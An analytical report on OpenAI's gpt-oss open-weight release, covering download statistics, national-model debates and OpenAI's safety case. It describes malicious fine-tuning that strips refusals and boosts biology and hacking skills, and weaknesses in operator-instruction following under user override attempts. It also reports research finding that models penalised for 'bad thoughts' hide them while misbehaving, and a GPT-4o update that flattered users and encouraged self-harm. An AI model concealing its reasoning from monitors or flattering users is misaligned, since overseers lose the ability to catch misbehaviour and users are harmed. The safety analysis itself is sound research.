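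### What the uptake figures measure

The data on the whole market is better than the data on governments. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed market figures and tracks about 1,500 open language models. Mozilla has more recent figures for traffic, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models researchers use in their papers.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
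|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for model files on Hugging Face | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American models 723 million, by March 2026 |
| Derived models | New models that people made by adapting existing ones | 70 per cent came from Chinese models in February 2026 |
| OpenRouter traffic | Tokens passing through a service that connects developers to many models | Seven of the top ten models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight |
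| Research papers | Papers that use only one family of models | Qwen in 22.0 per cent, gpt-oss in 0.7 per cent |

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, just before gpt-oss came out. Their lead then grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads by March 2026, though OpenAI's release may have slowed that growth.

The two gpt-oss models were nevertheless very popular. By 23 May 2026, people and programs had downloaded gpt-oss-20b 68.3 million times and gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times. Each was the most downloaded model in its size class, and the runner-up to the larger model had only 6.1 million downloads. Lambert and Brand also compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b still had 20 times as many.

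The Qwen family leads because Alibaba publishes so many models, especially small ones. OpenAI did well in the parts of the market it entered, but about three quarters of the tracked downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and gpt-oss has none that small.

The result also depends on which models are counted. In *The ATOM Report*, Chinese models account for more than half of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers a much wider range of models, puts their share at 17.1 per cent over a recent year, still more than the American share. The share of research papers may understate interest in gpt-oss, since researchers had less time to use it than the older Qwen models.

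Moonshot's Kimi K3 competes for different customers, those who would otherwise pay for the best hosted models. Mozilla reports that it ranked first for building websites in a test where developers compared results without knowing which model had made them. It scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. It was weaker at professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which under the standard formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. Model developers ran most of these tests themselves, but K3 was clearly much closer to the best closed models than gpt-oss was by then.

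None of these figures shows which models governments use. A ministry might download gpt-oss once and copy it to a hundred servers, which would count as one download, while a company's automatic testing system could add hundreds by downloading it every night. The regional totals also group downloads by the developer's location, not the user's, so a Kenyan official who downloads Qwen adds one to the Chinese total.

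OpenRouter measures use more directly, but only for requests that pass through its own service. It does not count a ministry that runs a model on its own machines, so the governments with the strongest reason to self-host are the least likely to appear in the data. The figures show that developers had many Chinese models to choose from and used them heavily, but not whether OpenAI's "swing states" chose American or Chinese AI.

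### The case for home-built models

Some people think a country needs its own model, whoever made the alternatives. Magnus Sahlgren, head of language research at AI Sweden, argues that for some uses, people who run a model on their own servers may also need to know what data went into it and how its developers trained it, so that they can trust it and check that it suits European values. gpt-oss does not meet this need because OpenAI kept its training data private.

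Switzerland's fully open national model, which a consortium trained on public supercomputers, meets this standard. A Swiss agency can inspect its training data, and the country can train a new version without waiting for a foreign company to publish one. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says the advantage is that the Swiss own something they could not have rented.

The usual objection to home-grown models is cost. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, promoted OpenAI for Countries at a forum in Malaysia in May 2025, where the argument, according to Fortune, was that home-grown competitors remain too expensive for most nations. OpenAI has an interest in governments believing this, but its own figures make the computing look affordable. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about $4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. That excludes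 staff, data, failed experiments and the years of research behind the final run, and a country would have to pay repeatedly to keep up.

The objection is strong against trying to match the best American or Chinese models every year, but weaker against building a modest national model for work where language and trust matter more than top scores. Countries can also share the cost, as in OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models in which AI Sweden takes part.

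Sweden has tried several of these routes at once. Six months after AI Sweden announced its work with gpt-oss, the government said it was developing its own Swedish-language model. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said, "A high-quality Swedish-language model is required," in The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026).

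## The safety case for the release and the objections to it

A company cannot correct its mistakes in a model after publishing the weights. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rollback with gpt-oss, which OpenAI can neither withdraw nor monitor.

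OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove refusals from any open-weight model, and people have already published thousands of models altered for that purpose. OpenAI therefore had to base its safety case on an estimate of the most dangerous version someone could make, rather than on how the released model behaved.

### Two questions about the worst case

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for measuring severe risks and choosing the safeguards a release needs. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability, the level below Critical, if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, that means it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

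OpenAI's ordinary tests placed the released gpt-oss-120b below High in all three categories. OpenAI then considered absolute risk, the total danger the model poses, by asking whether an attacker could fine-tune it to High in biology or cybersecurity. It also considered marginal risk, the danger added to what is already available, by asking whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

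OpenAI left self-improvement out of the fine-tuning tests because the model was far from High capability in that category and a little more training was unlikely to change that. The model came closest to High in biology. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product launched in July 2025, as High in biology.

### The malicious fine-tuning study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. OpenAI assumed the attacker would be a skilled team with specialist data, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using its own training methods, OpenAI made one version that almost never refused requests, one trained for biology and one trained for hacking. It did not release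 any of them.

They compared these versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below High too.

The main biology results came from four tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
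|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% (consensus of experts) | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

The model was good at answering written questions but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. On ProtocolQA, no model reached the median expert's score of 42 per cent. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write out procedures they had used themselves and that were not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Twelve experts with doctorates set the human baseline.

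Wallace and colleagues found that the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It matched or slightly outscored the best Chinese model on three tests and clearly outscored it on TroubleshootingBench. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the worst-case versions scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

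Training for hacking achieved much less. On professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text, the improvement was within the margin of error. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on a live system.

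OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. Every model scored 0 per cent without hints. OpenAI's study implies that some attempts succeeded with hints, but its model card reports no successes. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released one, which may explain the difference.

Most of the model's hacking failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. That was reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about its successors, because developers work hard to remove these general weaknesses.

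OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning.

### Filtered training data

OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. It filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets.

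Cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is about as capable in general, had no such cut. Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better on biology tests once they had trained away its refusals, but the two models performed similarly. The researchers suggest one upside is that an attacker may gain little by putting the missing data back, though they did not test this and list it among the study's limits.

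Filtering can work better than this. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. They conclude that the details of filtering matter, and complain that developers rarely publish enough of them to compare methods.

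### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers called urgent. As a result, it added training data on laboratory errors and reported tasks the model refused to do separately from tasks it was unable to do.

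METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the recommendations, and that OpenAI carried out eight of them and partly addressed another. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

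METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it had set them.

The safety case relies on the claim that o3 was below the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. It later fell short on TroubleshootingBench too. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it imperfectly represents real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did poorly on these tests, but they can't tell how much better it would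 have had to do for OpenAI to keep the weights private.

Even so, OpenAI reported testing gpt-oss for malicious fine-tuning before release, and Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer did the same.

### Ordinary use and research

The fine-tuning study concerns catastrophic misuse. For everyday misuse, OpenAI reports in the model card that the released models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but were worse at obeying an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instructions 78 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini. A public body that builds an assistant on gpt-oss therefore needs its own filters or further training to make up the difference.

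Sam Altman hoped that the release would "enable new kinds of research", according to Fortune. One possible subject is the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's earlier research found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them while still misbehaving. The company therefore put no direct training pressure on the reasoning text of gpt-oss, so that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The text can contain false or offensive material, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered. Monitoring also protects only people who choose to do it, and an attacker with a private copy will not choose to.

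In its launch post, OpenAI also announced a red-teaming challenge, with $500,000 in prizes for people who found new safety problems in the models. Such a contest can improve later models and help people who run gpt-oss protect their systems. But OpenAI opened it when it released the models, so the findings came too late to affect the decision to publish.

### How far the evidence supports the decision

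Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. This makes those models look weaker than they could be and exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added. The bias works against OpenAI, because the true marginal risk in biology was probably smaller than the study suggests. The absolute risk is no lower, though, and if anything the open models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores showed.

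The estimate of absolute risk could be too low for other reasons. The training sets were small and the tools simple. The hacking data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and none measured whether the model helped a novice do more in a laboratory. METR also notes that the study left out better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for good reasons and then publishes the result. However, OpenAI used better training methods than most attackers have, which could make the estimate too high.

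Marginal risk also depends on when a company measures it. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Their arrival made the release look safer without making gpt-oss any less dangerous.

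Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels", even if no single release makes a clear jump. Suppose companies approve any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open one, and serious danger begins 15 points above today's best. Five releases could reach that level, and each would be approved. The researchers therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

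### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

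AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the networks in them have no active defenders. It also doubts that the estimate can predict whether open models will match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. But refusals barely hindered its testers, and open models were cheaper to run. One long attempt cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders who can use the best closed models therefore have a few months to fix their systems before similar skills become available without safeguards.

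The United States has no government check on open weights during that window. The White House's August 2026 framework for testing advanced models before release excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them afterwards, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources because the government has not published the framework. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* for the Daily Signal.

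Judged on safety alone, the exemption is backwards. A company can repair or withdraw a hosted model but can't recall weights it has released, so testing before release matters most for open models. The practical defence is that the framework is voluntary and the strongest open models are Chinese. The consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Extending it to open weights would mainly affect American developers, including OpenAI if it published a successor to gpt-oss.

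Aidan Clark, whom ActuIA identified in 2025 as the head of OpenAI's open-weight project, has complained that the debate moved from safety to sovereignty. Events in summer 2026 support his complaint. Washington argued over whether Americans should use Chinese models while leaving American models out of its testing. But safety and sovereignty are hard to separate. A government that runs its own copy of a model gains control because OpenAI can no longer monitor or withdraw that copy.

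Simon Hedlin argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that if the United States gives up on open weights, the world will use Chinese models that are more dangerous. He says American laboratories have the talent and computing power to develop better safeguards, which they could spread through their own releases and share with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two countries would find it easier to agree on rules if both had strong open models to regulate.

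To bring this about, Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin also wants agencies that need to run their own systems to favour American open models, and closed laboratories to sell other American companies the right to train on their models' answers.

Safer American models would help ordinary users in ways such as resisting hijacking. They would do much less to stop a determined attacker, who can download whichever model is most useful and least protected. Hedlin's plan also needs safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and nobody has yet built reliable ones. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas.

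| Area | Where research stands |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Promising for whole scientific fields, uncertain where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in hacking |
| Making models resist tampering | Outside testers have undone the best methods with at most several hundred steps of further training |
| Testing altered models | No standard method, and most developers report no such tests |
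| Releasing in stages | Developers can keep part of a model on their own servers at first, but this slows it down and attackers may reconstruct the hidden part |
| Tracing copies | Marks hidden in the weights can identify a model, but are hard to make both durable and unnoticeable |

Even a method that resisted attacks for ten times longer might not help much. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

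### Whether the same reasoning would clear a stronger model

In 2025 OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was no better than o3 and that o3 was below High. It could not make the same argument today by comparing an open model with its best models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open model slightly weaker than Astra would not necessarily be safe.

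The biology results are also less reassuring now. In 2025 gpt-oss fell short mainly at finding errors in laboratory work, but AISI has since reported that the best models outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. This does not show that open models can do the same. AISI's estimate of the gap between open models and the best models covers only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying it to other fields.

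The marginal risk of a new American open model has become easier to dismiss. Even a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss might add very little to the risk already posed by GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. A company that considered only marginal risk could release such a model, but it might have to withhold it if it also considered absolute risk. OpenAI committed to considering both, and its framework requires safeguards for highly capable models. But most of the safeguards it uses for hosted models, such as monitoring and account bans, stop working once people can download the weights.

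Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High, and safe releases would then need new methods. They suggested building models that resist harmful retraining and spending more on society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.
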